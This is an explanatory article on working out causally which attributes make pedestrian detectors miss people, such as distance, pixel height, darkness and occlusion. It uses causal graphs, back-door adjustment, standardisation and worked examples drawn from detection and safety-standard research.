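# Working out which attribute causes a detector to miss pedestrians

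## Why does a high miss rate not show what caused the misses?

A pedestrian detector is a program that locates people in camera images. Carmakers use them for automatic emergency braking and automated driving. Most current detectors are neural networks trained on images in which human annotators marked the pedestrians. No detector finds everyone, and detectors tend to miss small figures far down the road, people half hidden behind parked cars and people walking in the dark more often than someone standing in daylight a few metres ahead.

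Developers want to know which of these properties causes the misses, because the remedy depends on it. But the properties tend to occur together. If most of the people in a set of night recordings are also far away, a high miss rate at night could mean that the detector copes badly with darkness or with distance.

### From boxes to miss rates

For each image, the network outputs boxes around suspected pedestrians, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. There are usually several overlapping boxes for the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box in each cluster and drops its neighbours. Developers also set a confidence threshold and ignore every box that scores below it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence for CityPersons, a common benchmark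 of street scenes.

Testers score the detector by comparing the remaining boxes with those the annotators drew. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A predicted box of the right size has an IoU of 0.6 if it sits a quarter of its width too far to one side, and 0.5, the usual minimum for a match, if it is off by a third of its width.

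In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) take the predicted boxes in order of confidence, highest first, and match each to the labelled pedestrian it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. A labelled pedestrian left without a box is a miss, or false negative. A group's miss rate is the share of its labelled pedestrians who are missed, and recall is one minus the miss rate.

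A pedestrian can count as missed in this sense even if the network detected them to some extent. A box with an IoU of 0.4 leaves its pedestrian unmatched, and so does a well-placed box whose confidence is just under the threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. ALFNet missed 7% of them with no confidence threshold and 61% with a threshold of 0.75, while Cascade R-CNN went from 1% to 11%. Because the miss rate depends on the threshold, a comparison between two groups of pedestrians needs the same threshold for both.

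### Slices

An attribute is a property of a pedestrian or a scene that people can name, such as distance, occlusion (how much of the person something else hides) or time of day. A slice is all the pedestrians in a dataset who share one or more attribute values. Testers tabulate miss rates by slice because an overall figure can hide a weak group. Among the clearly visible pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images, Feifel and colleagues counted 1,269 in the background and 348 in the foreground. They defined the foreground as the distance a car needs to brake from 30 km/h, about 22 metres. An average over all these pedestrians therefore mostly describes people whom the car is in no immediate danger of hitting.

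CityPersons has standard slices by visibility. The "bare" slice contains pedestrians with at least 90% of their box visible, and the "heavy" slice contains those with less than 65%. Pedestrians in both slices are at least 50 pixels tall in the image. In the comparison by Feifel and colleagues, the published detector BGCNet has a miss rate of 6.1% on the bare slice and 43.9% on the heavy one, averaged over nine threshold settings.

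The raw gap is the difference between two miss rates, with nothing else taken into account. It shows where a detector is weak, but not why. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* warns that a low score along one attribute may come from an interplay of several, such as location, contrast and occlusion. On KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of visible ones. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away, at 16.9 metres on average against 13.2. Less than four metres of extra distance is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference in miss rate, but it may explain some of it, and the two rates alone cannot show how much.

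### Day and night: an invented example

The following numbers are invented. A test set contains 1,000 pedestrians recorded by day and 1,000 recorded at night, and the testers have labelled each one as near or far.

| Light | Distance | Pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Near | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Day | Far | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Day | All | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Night | Near | 300 | 30 | 10% |
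| Night | Far | 700 | 315 | 45% |
| Night | All | 1,000 | 345 | 34.5% |

The detector misses 12% of pedestrians by day and 34.5% at night, but darkness accounts for only 5 points of this 22.5-point gap. At night the miss rate rises from 5% to 10% for near pedestrians and from 40% to 45% for far ones. The other 17.5 points arise because 70% of the pedestrians in the night recordings are far away, compared with 20% by day. Distance adds 35 points to the miss rate in either light, and multiplying that by the 50-percentage-point difference in the share of far pedestrians gives 17.5. A tester who tabulates by light alone sees only the full gap and may well conclude that the detector is almost three times as bad in the dark.

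The 5 points are an adjusted gap, the difference that remains after making another attribute comparable. Analysts can also calculate it by standardisation, which means recomputing both overall miss rates for the same mix of distances. The adjusted gap is due entirely to darkness only if the near pedestrians at night resemble those by day in every other way that affects detection, and the same is true of the far pedestrians. If people at night were more often half hidden, occlusion would account for part of the 5 points.

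*MobileOcc* (2025), which introduces a dataset for mobile robots, reports a manual check of 300 frames in which recall fell at night, and it attributes the fall to low illumination. That is plausible, but recall could also have fallen because the people in the night frames were farther from the robot. Supporting the attribution therefore requires comparing distances as well as recall.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

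Statisticians distinguish several roles that a third variable can play in the relationship between two others. A confounder affects both the attribute and the chance of a miss, and so distorts the raw gap in miss rates. In the invented example, distance does not make it night, so something else must explain why the two are related. Perhaps the recording crew drove through narrow shopping streets by day and along wide arterial roads after dark. The choice of route would then have affected both the light and the distance to the pedestrians, and the distance would have affected the misses.

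The route is plainly the confounder here, but distance can count as one too. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, tested six candidate definitions against two requirements. Controlling for all confounders should remove the distortion, and each confounder should help to remove it in some setting. Only one definition met both requirements. Under that definition, a variable is a confounder if it belongs to some minimal set of variables whose control is enough to remove the distortion. In the example, holding distance fixed is enough if the route affects misses only through distance, so an analyst who has distance labels does not need a record of the route. Distance labels would not be enough if the arterial roads also had poorer street lighting or more parked cars.

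A mediator is a variable through which an attribute has its effect. Distance acts largely through pixel height, because a person farther away is smaller in the image and gives the detector less information. An analyst who compares near and far pedestrians of equal pixel height removes most of the effect of distance, and may wrongly conclude that distance is harmless. *Not always towards the null* describes this error as a form of overadjustment, which biases the estimate of the total effect, meaning the whole effect of changing the attribute.

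The same variable can be a confounder in one dataset and a mediator in another. Suppose the crew drove identical routes by day and night, but people kept farther from the road after dark. Night would then cause the greater distances. The total effect of night would be the full 22.5 points, and its direct effect, the part that does not pass through distance, would be 5 points. The table of counts would be the same. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, stress that it is generally impossible to determine which role a variable plays from statistical analysis alone. The analyst has to decide beforehand, from knowledge of how the data came about.

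A collider is a common effect of two variables. Selecting data by a collider can create an association between those variables even if they are unrelated, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains. Successful detection is a collider because both darkness and occlusion affect it. In another invented case, there are 1,000 pedestrians by day and 1,000 at night, and half of each group is occluded. The detector finds 475 of the visible people and 400 of the occluded ones by day, and 400 and 200 at night. Someone who looks only at detected pedestrians will see that 46% are occluded by day and 33% at night, and may infer that people are less often occluded after dark, when in fact the selection produced the difference. The detections in *Occlusion for Free* raise a related problem because they favour the easier occluded cases. The evaluation therefore includes a run on all 709 annotated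 test pedestrians without a detector.

### Which slice, which attribute, which person

A miss rate can help answer three questions, each of which requires different evidence. Counting misses is enough to find out which slice is weak. In the day and night example, the detector does worst on far pedestrians at night, missing 45% of them. A developer who only needs to know where the detector is unreliable needs no other evidence.

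To find out which attribute is responsible for misses on average, a developer has to ask what would happen under an intervention, where an attribute is set to a chosen value instead of observed at the value it happens to have. For example, the developer could ask what the miss rate would be if the same pedestrians stood in the same places in daylight. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines the average causal effect as the expected difference in outcome if everyone received one value of the attribute rather than the other. A developer can estimate this effect from road recordings only by assuming that no unrecorded confounder remains.

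Explaining why the detector missed one particular person is harder still. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin bet that pays $10,000 for a correct guess. Guessing heads pays the same on average as guessing tails, but someone who guessed heads and lost would have won $10,000 by guessing tails. Explaining a single case requires comparing a known outcome with one that did not happen, and nobody can observe both for the same case.

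In the invented figures, the detector misses 45 of 100 far pedestrians at night and 40 of the same 100 by day. Even if only the light changes, these rates don't determine what share of the night misses darkness caused. If the 40 are all among the 45, darkness made the difference for 5 of the 45 people missed at night, or 11%. But headlights and shadows might make some people easier to detect and others harder. All 45 could then be among the 60 whom the detector finds by day, and darkness would have made the difference for every one of them. Wang and colleagues call this share the probability of necessity, and point out that even a randomised experiment does not reveal how the two outcomes are related in individuals. Measuring the share would require the same scene in both lights, which is possible in a simulator but not with a road recording.

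### Remedies and triggering conditions

The usual response to a weak slice is to collect more training images of it. In the day and night example, removing all 5 points that night adds would lower the miss rate at night only from 34.5% to 29.5%, still more than twice the rate by day. Halving the 35 points that distance adds would lower it to about 22%. Night images from the same roads might help a little more than this suggests, because most of the people in them are far away, but night images of people close to the car would do little about distance, which is the main problem. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) drew a similar conclusion about a simulated pedestrian model. The detector's weakness on that model almost disappeared when they compared it with similar pedestrians, and they concluded that more training data for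 it would be ineffective.

Safety rules also call for identifying causes. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" of a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour (ISO, 2022). The condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is a shortcoming in the system's specification or performance. In an example from *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), the insufficiency is that the vehicle cannot correctly predict the behaviour of occluded pedestrians, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in an occluded area. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), Clause 7 of the standard requires developers to identify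 and analyse functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards body.

The ISO standard has a separate term, "potential triggering condition", for a condition that has not yet been shown to set off the reaction. A raw miss rate of 34.5% at night is a good reason to list darkness as a potential triggering condition, but removing it from the list or dropping the word "potential" requires evidence of how darkness affects the detector. The standard also allows for several conditions acting together, so the right entry may be a distant pedestrian in the dark. A miss also does not always create a hazard, because a detector that misses someone 60 metres away and detects them a second later may still leave the car ample time to brake.

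Whether developers can isolate a condition depends on which comparisons they choose. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied a detector that finds cars with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. They treated far distance and rain as potential triggering conditions. They used a switch between two datasets only as a control, because it changed the sensor, the location, the mix of objects and the trained detector all at once.

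Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021) write in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* that ISO's earlier specification of 2019 listed scenario factors but gave no concrete steps for modelling them. They asked experts to draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables are assumed to influence which others. In the experts' graph, weather affects the road surface and the illumination, both of these affect reflections, and reflections and occlusion affect misses. The researchers then used about twenty thousand lidar records to estimate the strength of each link. They relied on the experts to choose the arrows partly because different graphs can imply the same statistical pattern in observational data.

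## How do size, distance, darkness and occlusion affect one another?

A causal graph for pedestrian detection has to show which of these attributes influence which others, and which influence misses directly. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing one. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, point out that an arrow only allows for a direct influence, whereas its absence rules one out. For a single camera on a car, geometry and optics determine most of the arrows. The arrows from place and time of day depend on how people use the recorded streets.

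### Pixel height

The pinhole model treats a camera as a box with one tiny hole, through which light travels in straight lines to the sensor. It gives a simple formula:

pixel height = focal length in pixels × body height / distance

*Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, relates pedestrians' distance to their height in pixels, using ten hours of video from the streets of Los Angeles recorded with a focal length of about 1,000 pixels. At this focal length, an adult of 1.7 metres is 85 pixels tall at 20 metres and 42.5 pixels tall at 40 metres. A child of 1.1 metres is 55 pixels tall at 20 metres, the same height in the image as the adult at about 31 metres. For a car travelling at 55 km/h, a person 80 pixels tall is about 1.5 seconds away and a person 30 pixels tall is about four seconds away. About 69% of the labelled pedestrians were between 30 and 80 pixels tall.

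Pixel height therefore has three arrows pointing into it, from focal length, body height and distance, which together determine it completely. In *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs*, Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2024) discuss variables of this kind, such as waist-to-hip ratio, and warn that a correlation between such a variable and one of its parents is tautological because it follows from the formula. The same caution applies to lists of influential attributes. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) found that distance, angular size and occlusion mattered most for camera-based detectors. Angular size is how large a person appears from the car, which depends on body size and distance, so distance and angular size partly describe the same influence.

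The formula also limits what an analyst can vary separately. With one camera the focal length is constant, so any two of pixel height, body height and distance determine the third. For example, a 1.7-metre adult in the recordings cannot be 85 pixels tall at 40 metres. Most adults are between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall, a ratio of about 1.3, while their distances may range from 5 to 80 metres, a ratio of 16. Differences in pixel height among adults therefore come mostly from differences in distance.

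Selecting people by pixel height can also create a correlation between distance and body height, because pixel height is a collider that depends on both. The standard CityPersons slices contain only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. With the 1,000-pixel camera, that limit would exclude a 1.7-metre adult beyond 34 metres and a 1.1-metre child beyond 22 metres. Between those distances, the slice would contain the adults but not the children, even if equal numbers of both were in the street.

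### Occlusion and visible pixels

The farther a pedestrian is from the camera, the more room there is for parked cars, street furniture and other people to come between them. Distance can therefore cause occlusion, which fits the KITTI figures, in which the occluded pedestrians were farther away on average. But a low obstacle can hide less of a person who is farther away. In an invented example, a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a car bonnet 1 metre high is 10 metres ahead of it. The bonnet hides the lowest 92 centimetres of a person 12 metres from the camera, but only the lowest 60 centimetres of a person 20 metres away.

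The diagram also needs an arrow from body height to occlusion. At 12 metres, the same bonnet hides 54% of the adult's height and 84% of the child's. This effect is probably common in real streets, since Dollár and colleagues found that obstacles mostly hide the feet and legs and leave the head visible. They attribute this to most obstacles standing on the ground.

Occlusion and pixel height both determine how many pixels of a person remain visible. Dollár and colleagues measured occlusion as the fraction of the box around the whole person that lies outside the box around the visible part. The full boxes' width averaged 0.41 times their height. At that ratio, the adult's box covers about 2,960 pixels at 20 metres and 740 at 40 metres. Hiding half of the adult at 20 metres leaves about 1,480 pixels, twice as many as the fully visible adult has at 40 metres. The half-hidden adult may still be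 harder to detect because the legs are hidden. Occlusion therefore needs a direct arrow to misses as well as one through visible pixels.

### Haze and headlights

Haze scatters light, so a distant person stands out less from the background. Contrast falls by a constant proportion with each metre. Visibility here means the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. In fog with a visibility of 500 metres, a person loses about 11% of their contrast at 20 metres and 26% at 50 metres. With a visibility of 6.3 kilometres, the lowest in the images that Kuznietsov and colleagues analysed, the loss at 50 metres is only about 2%. The small influence of weather in their results is therefore weak evidence about the effect of fog.

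At night, distance also affects brightness. Light from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so a person at 40 metres receives about a quarter of the light from the headlamps that reaches someone at 20 metres. The rule is approximate because headlamps do not light the road evenly. Street lamps weaken the effect, and in daylight it practically disappears. The effect of distance therefore depends on how dark it is, which is called an interaction. In the graph, ambient light and distance both have arrows to brightness, but the arrows do not show how the two combine. An analyst who suspects an interaction has to estimate the effect of distance separately by day and at night.

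### Place and time of day

Place and time of day affect pedestrians' distance from the car, their occlusion and the ambient light. A shopping street at noon and an arterial road at midnight, for example, differ in all three. The effects on distance and occlusion come through crowding and street layout. Crowding can also cause misses directly. When two people stand close together, non-maximum suppression may treat their boxes as duplicates and discard one.

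The following table contains the whole graph. Each row names a variable and the variables with arrows into it.

| Variable | Direct influences |
|---|---|
| Crowding and street layout | Place, time of day |
| Ambient light | Place, time of day |
| Distance | Crowding and street layout |
| Pixel height | Focal length, body height, distance |
| Occlusion | Distance, body height, crowding and street layout |
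| Visible pixels | Pixel height, occlusion |
| Contrast | Distance, haze |
| Brightness | Ambient light, distance |
| Miss | Visible pixels, occlusion, contrast, brightness, crowding |

Some of the missing arrows are open to dispute. Body height has no arrows into it, which would be wrong for recordings made outside schools in the morning. There is also no arrow from ambient light to distance, although people may keep farther from the road after dark. An analyst with reason to expect either effect would have to add the arrow and might then have to adjust for different variables.

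### Total and direct effects

The total effect of distance on misses includes its effects through pixel height, occlusion, contrast and brightness. The direct effect considered here excludes the effect through pixel height.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses 6% of adults at 20 metres and 30% at 40 metres, in streets with the same layout and crowding. The total effect of the extra 20 metres is 24 percentage points. A lens with twice the focal length would make adults at 40 metres as tall in the image as those at 20 metres with the original lens. If the detector then missed 11% of them, the direct effect of distance at that pixel height would be 5 points, due to occlusion, haze and weaker light from the headlights. The longer lens would have removed the other 19 points by making the adults larger in the image.

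Comparing people of equal pixel height removes these 19 points, an overadjustment that hides most of the effect of distance. In clear daylight without occlusion, distance acts almost entirely through pixel height, so the comparison would show almost no effect of distance even if the detector missed nearly everyone beyond 60 metres.

With a single lens, comparing people of the same pixel height at different distances does not isolate the direct effect of distance either. Their pixel heights can match only if their body heights differ, as with the child at 20 metres and the adult at 31. Any difference in their miss rates could then be due to the child's proportions or to the bonnet hiding more of the child. If body height were also held fixed, the two people would have to be at the same distance, so the effect of distance could not be measured. Separating distance from pixel height requires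 a second focal length, which is easy to arrange in a simulator.

The effects along different causal paths do not always add up to the total effect. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, illustrate this with made-up figures for a car with two sensors. Heavy traffic impairs one sensor by increasing occlusion and the other directly. The combined system rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. Compared with light traffic, heavy traffic multiplies misses by 1.19 through occlusion alone, by 8.13 through the direct path alone and by 9.64 in total. The two paths account for 2% and 82% of the increase, respectively. The remaining 16% arises only when both sensors get worse together.

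### The back-door rule

To estimate a total effect from recordings, an analyst needs to know which variables to make comparable, and can use the back-door rule to find them from the graph. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path starts with an arrow into the attribute under study, so it can create an association with misses that the attribute did not cause. For example, one back-door path runs from distance back to street layout, then forward to occlusion and on to misses.

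As Koopmann and colleagues explain, a set of variables is sufficient if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the attribute affects. Holding a variable on a path fixed usually blocks the path, but a path through a collider is already blocked, and holding fixed the collider or something it influences opens it. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) show in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* that even a variable that comes before the attribute in time can introduce bias if it has two unrecorded causes, one of which also affects the attribute and the other the outcome.

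Once the analyst has chosen a sufficient set S, the effect of setting attribute X to the value x follows from the adjustment formula:

P(miss | do(X = x)) = Σ P(miss | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s), summed over all values s

The "do" marks an intervention. The formula is a form of standardisation that averages the miss rates in the strata of S, weighting each by its stratum's share of the whole dataset.

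Gansch and colleagues invented an example in which this changes the conclusion. It is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%. Weather affects both the luminance of objects and the chance that the detector misses them. When luminance is high, the detector misses 4% of objects in sun, 8% in rain and 10.5% in snow. Weighting these rates by how often each kind of weather occurs gives 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%. The right-hand column below shows the results of the same calculation for the other luminance levels, using their probability tables.

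| Luminance | Observed miss rate | Miss rate adjusted for weather |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

High luminance has the lowest observed miss rate because it mostly occurs in sunshine, but it has the highest after adjustment. Brightening the camera images on the basis of the observed rates would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas shifting them towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

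### Which adjustment answers which question

Applied to the graph of the pedestrian attributes, the back-door rule gives a different set of variables for each question.

| Question | Make comparable | Allow to differ |
|---|---|---|
| How much does distance add in total? | Crowding and street layout | Pixel height, occlusion, contrast, brightness |
| How much does distance add apart from making people smaller in the image? | Crowding and street layout, body height, pixel height (needs a second focal length) | Occlusion, contrast, brightness |
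| How much does darkness add? | Crowding and street layout | Brightness |
| How much does occlusion add? | Distance, body height, crowding and street layout | Visible pixels |
| How much does being short add? | Nothing, if children and adults use the same streets at the same times | Pixel height, occlusion |

Distance affects occlusion, so it confounds estimates of occlusion's effect on missed detections, and occlusion mediates part of distance's effect. If an analyst puts both into one model, the estimate for occlusion may be a total effect, but the estimate for distance leaves out whatever distance does through occlusion.

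In clear daylight, distance and body height affect misses only through pixel height and occlusion, so a study of occlusion can adjust for pixel height instead of both. This is useful for datasets that have boxes but no distances. It does not work at night, because the farther of two people with the same pixel height receives less light from the headlights. When the question is about the total effect of distance, adjusting for body height does not bias the estimate, because body height affects misses but does not affect distance. It may also make the estimate more precise, as Cinelli and colleagues note for variables of this type.

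### A graph drawn by experts

Two lidar experts drew the graph that Adee and colleagues used. It has seven nodes: weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, occlusion, truncation (part of the object lies outside the field of view) and whether the detector found or missed the object. A chain of arrows runs from weather through reflection to misses, and occlusion and truncation each have a direct arrow to misses. The data came from four lidar sensors on a car's roof, recorded mostly on highways near Stuttgart, so they concern vehicles far more than pedestrians.

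The researchers accounted for distance by dividing the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres, rather than by making distance a node. Each cell had its own Bayesian network, a graph in which every node has a table of probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. The networks had the same arrows and differed only in their tables, which the researchers filled in by counting records. For example, if a cell contained 40 records with a largely occluded object, no truncation and strong reflections, and the detector missed 10 of the objects, the table entry for a miss would be 25% (invented figures). Comparing occlusion levels within a cell keeps distance roughly constant, which the back-door rule requires for estimating the effect of occlusion.

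However, some cells have few records. For fully visible objects, the map of miss rates had zeros next to much higher values, and the experts asked for more data there. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, had the same problem with a grid that they also split by four levels of visibility. They used a statistical model that pulls each cell's estimate towards those of its neighbours, most strongly where the cell has little data.

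The maps by Adee and colleagues showed fewer misses near the car, and more misses for largely occluded objects than for fully visible ones. The researchers also drew what they called causal inference maps, which show, for each cell, the probability that a condition was present given that the detector missed the object. This probability was higher for large occlusion than for daylight, and considerably higher far from the car. The researchers concluded that large occlusion had more impact on misses than daylight did.

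That conclusion does not follow from these maps, because the probability depends on how common the condition is. If 90% of all records were from daytime and light made no difference to the detector, 90% of the misses would still occur by day. Gansch worked on the lidar study and later led a paper that classed it as work with a causal structure but only correlational inference. The ordinary maps of miss rates by occlusion level come closer to a causal answer. No arrow in the experts' graph points to occlusion, so there is no back-door path to block. The difference in miss rate between occluded and visible objects within a cell is therefore the effect of occlusion. This holds only if the experts were right to leave those arrows out.

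The data could not confirm that the networks' arrows pointed the right way. The networks predicted misses with 72% to 76% accuracy, depending on which condition the researchers supplied, but a network with some arrows reversed may predict equally well. Gansch and colleagues show with luminance and detection that researchers can determine an arrow's direction only by intervening.

### Looking for missing arrows

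In the companion paper, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) checked whether the experts had left something out. They filled in the tables from 80% of the lidar data and used the rest for testing. For each test record, they looked up the probability the network assigned to the outcome, then calculated a p-value, the share of training records with outcomes at least as improbable. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its records had p-values below 0.05. On average, this left less than 4% of the test scenes for the experts to inspect.

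In one run, the test for misses flagged 62 scenes. The experts suggested at least one new explanation for 33 of them and found none for the rest. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each. They also named labelling errors, which are faults in the test data rather than the detector, eight times. The researchers then added some of the suggested arrows to the graph, filled in the tables again and counted how many scenes the test still flagged.

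| Change to the graph | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density → misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density → occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density → reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity → misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban → misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation removed | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The comparison of highway and urban driving was inconclusive mainly because the dataset had 199,645 highway points and only 863 urban ones. The graph did not include vehicle dimensions, the attribute closest to body height, although the experts had named them as often as traffic density.

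A fall in flagged scenes is evidence that traffic density is associated with both occlusion and misses, but it does not establish the direction of causation. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that traffic density may not be a confounder and that a third, missing variable could govern its effect on misses. The experts' judgement that traffic causes occlusion is plausible, since vehicles hide one another. It is less certain that traffic causes misses, because dense traffic may coincide with other conditions that the labels do not cover.

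If both arrows are right, the earlier maps overstate or understate the effect of occlusion. Heavily occluded objects are more often in dense traffic, which also affects misses, so the comparison within each cell would have to adjust for traffic density. A made-up example from Gansch and colleagues, in which traffic density and object size both influence occlusion, illustrates the difference this can make. The overall miss rate is 2.49 times the rate among objects that happen to be unoccluded, but removing all occlusion while leaving traffic and object sizes unchanged would reduce the miss rate by a factor of only 1.97.

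## Does a gap survive when pedestrians are compared at the same size, distance or light?

Stratification is the simplest way to control for the variables that an analyst has identified from a causal graph. The analyst divides the pedestrians into strata, or groups whose members are alike in those variables, and compares miss rates within each stratum. If a detector's miss rate is still higher at night than by day among pedestrians at the same distance, distance cannot fully explain the gap.

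### Standardising the day and night miss rates

Direct standardisation combines the strata into a single miss rate for each group:

standardised miss rate = Σ (share of stratum s) × (miss rate in stratum s), summed over all strata

The calculation uses each group's own miss rates but the same shares for both groups. In the invented day and night example, 1,100 of the 2,000 pedestrians are near and 900 are far, so the pooled shares are 55% and 45%.

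- Day: 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 40% = 20.75%
- Night: 0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 45% = 25.75%

The adjusted gap is again 5 points, but it is rather uncertain. Only 200 of the day pedestrians are far away, yet their miss rate carries 45% of the weight. If each pedestrian counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points, and those 200 pedestrians contribute more than half of the variance.

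Darkness adds 5 points at both distances in this example, so the adjusted gap is the same whatever the mix of near and far pedestrians. Suppose instead that darkness adds 2 points for near pedestrians and 20 for far ones. The adjusted gap is then 5.6 points with the day recordings' mix of distances, 10.1 with the pooled mix and 14.6 with the night recordings' mix. The last figure is how much darkness adds for the people recorded at night. When the gaps differ this much between strata, analysts should also report them separately.

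Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend weighted comparisons of this kind for studies of demographic groups. They show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently on two groups if one contains more hard cases. They also warn that if some people were more likely than others to be included in the dataset, neither raw nor weighted comparisons are reliable without an explicit assumption about that selection.

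### Pose and hidden joints

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied body pose and checked their results for size. They classified the 194,909 pedestrians in their EuroCity Persons images, all more than 60 pixels tall, using 17 labelled points on the body, such as knees and elbows, and the direction each person faced. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors' average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs close together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was 4.9 points higher for straight elbows than for bent ones. For people seen from the side, it was 3.0 points higher than for those seen from the front and 6.3 points higher than for those seen from behind.

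The researchers then repeated every comparison using only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. Every gap kept its sign and none changed by more than 1.5 points, so they concluded that size has a negligible effect on the pose gaps. This is fairly convincing for leg position. If the detectors missed people with their legs together because those people were smaller, leaving out the smaller half should have narrowed the gap, but it changed by only 0.1 points.

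The evidence is weaker for the gap between side and front views, which grew from 3.0 points in the full dataset to about 4.2 among taller people. The full dataset includes those taller people, so this comparison understates how much the gap differs between small and large pedestrians. If both views have a similar mix of sizes, the gap among people under 110 pixels would be about 1.8 points, less than half the gap among taller ones. Size seems to affect how large the gap is, but does not create it.

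A single cut also leaves people of very different sizes in the same group. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult is 110 pixels tall at about 15 metres and 340 pixels tall at 5 metres. If the people with their legs together were mostly at the far end of that range, size could still account for part of the gap. Comparing people within four or five size bands would be a better test, and the dataset is easily large enough for that. The check also did not hold occlusion fixed.

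Khoshkdahan and colleagues also compared, for each joint, people who had it hidden with people who had it visible. On average, the miss rate was 21.1 points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, 12.2 points higher for the upper body and 4.7 points higher for the head. The comparisons did not hold the rest of the body fixed, and someone with a hidden ankle usually has hidden knees too, so these differences don't establish that detectors rely on legs more than on heads.

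Suppose, as an invented example, that every hidden joint adds 4 percentage points to the miss rate, whichever joint it is. People with a hidden ankle have 10 hidden joints on average and people with a visible ankle have 5, so their miss rates differ by 20 points. An eye is often hidden because the person is facing away, so people with a hidden eye have only 7 hidden joints on average, against 6 for people with a visible eye, and the gap is 4 points. The ankle would then appear five times as important as the eye, even though both matter equally.

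In the real data, about half the pedestrians had hidden eyes and 30% faced away from the camera. The detectors missed people facing away less often than people facing the camera, which would narrow the gaps for eyes and noses further. To find out whether legs matter more, an analyst would have to compare people with the same amount of the body hidden but different parts. Such comparisons may be scarce in street scenes, where obstacles mostly hide the legs.

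### Occlusion within distance bands

*Occlusion for Free* divides pedestrians by distance for a different purpose. Its score indicates whether a detected person is partly hidden, using two estimates of the person's distance. The first is based on the height of the box around the person, which changes little under occlusion. The second is the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, taken from a neural network that estimates the depth of each pixel. If a parked car hides someone's legs, the nearest surface is the car, so the second estimate is shorter. The two estimates were 20.8 and 13.6 metres for one occluded pedestrian, and 10.5 and 10.7 metres for a visible one.

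The occluded pedestrians in the KITTI images were farther away on average, so the score might have worked just by picking out distant people. The researchers therefore tested it within distance bands. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen occluded person as more likely to be occluded than a randomly chosen visible one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1.

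| Distance | Visible people | Heavily occluded people | AUC of the score | AUC of distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 137 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.594 |
| 10–20 m | 156 | 55 | 0.894 | 0.457 |
| Over 20 m | 112 | 41 | 0.925 | 0.469 |
| All | 420 | 107 | 0.909 | 0.624 |

The last column shows whether each distance band is narrow enough to make occluded and visible people comparable. The two farther bands are, because within them distance predicts whether a person is occluded no better than guessing. The result for the nearest band is less certain because that band contains only 10 heavily occluded people.

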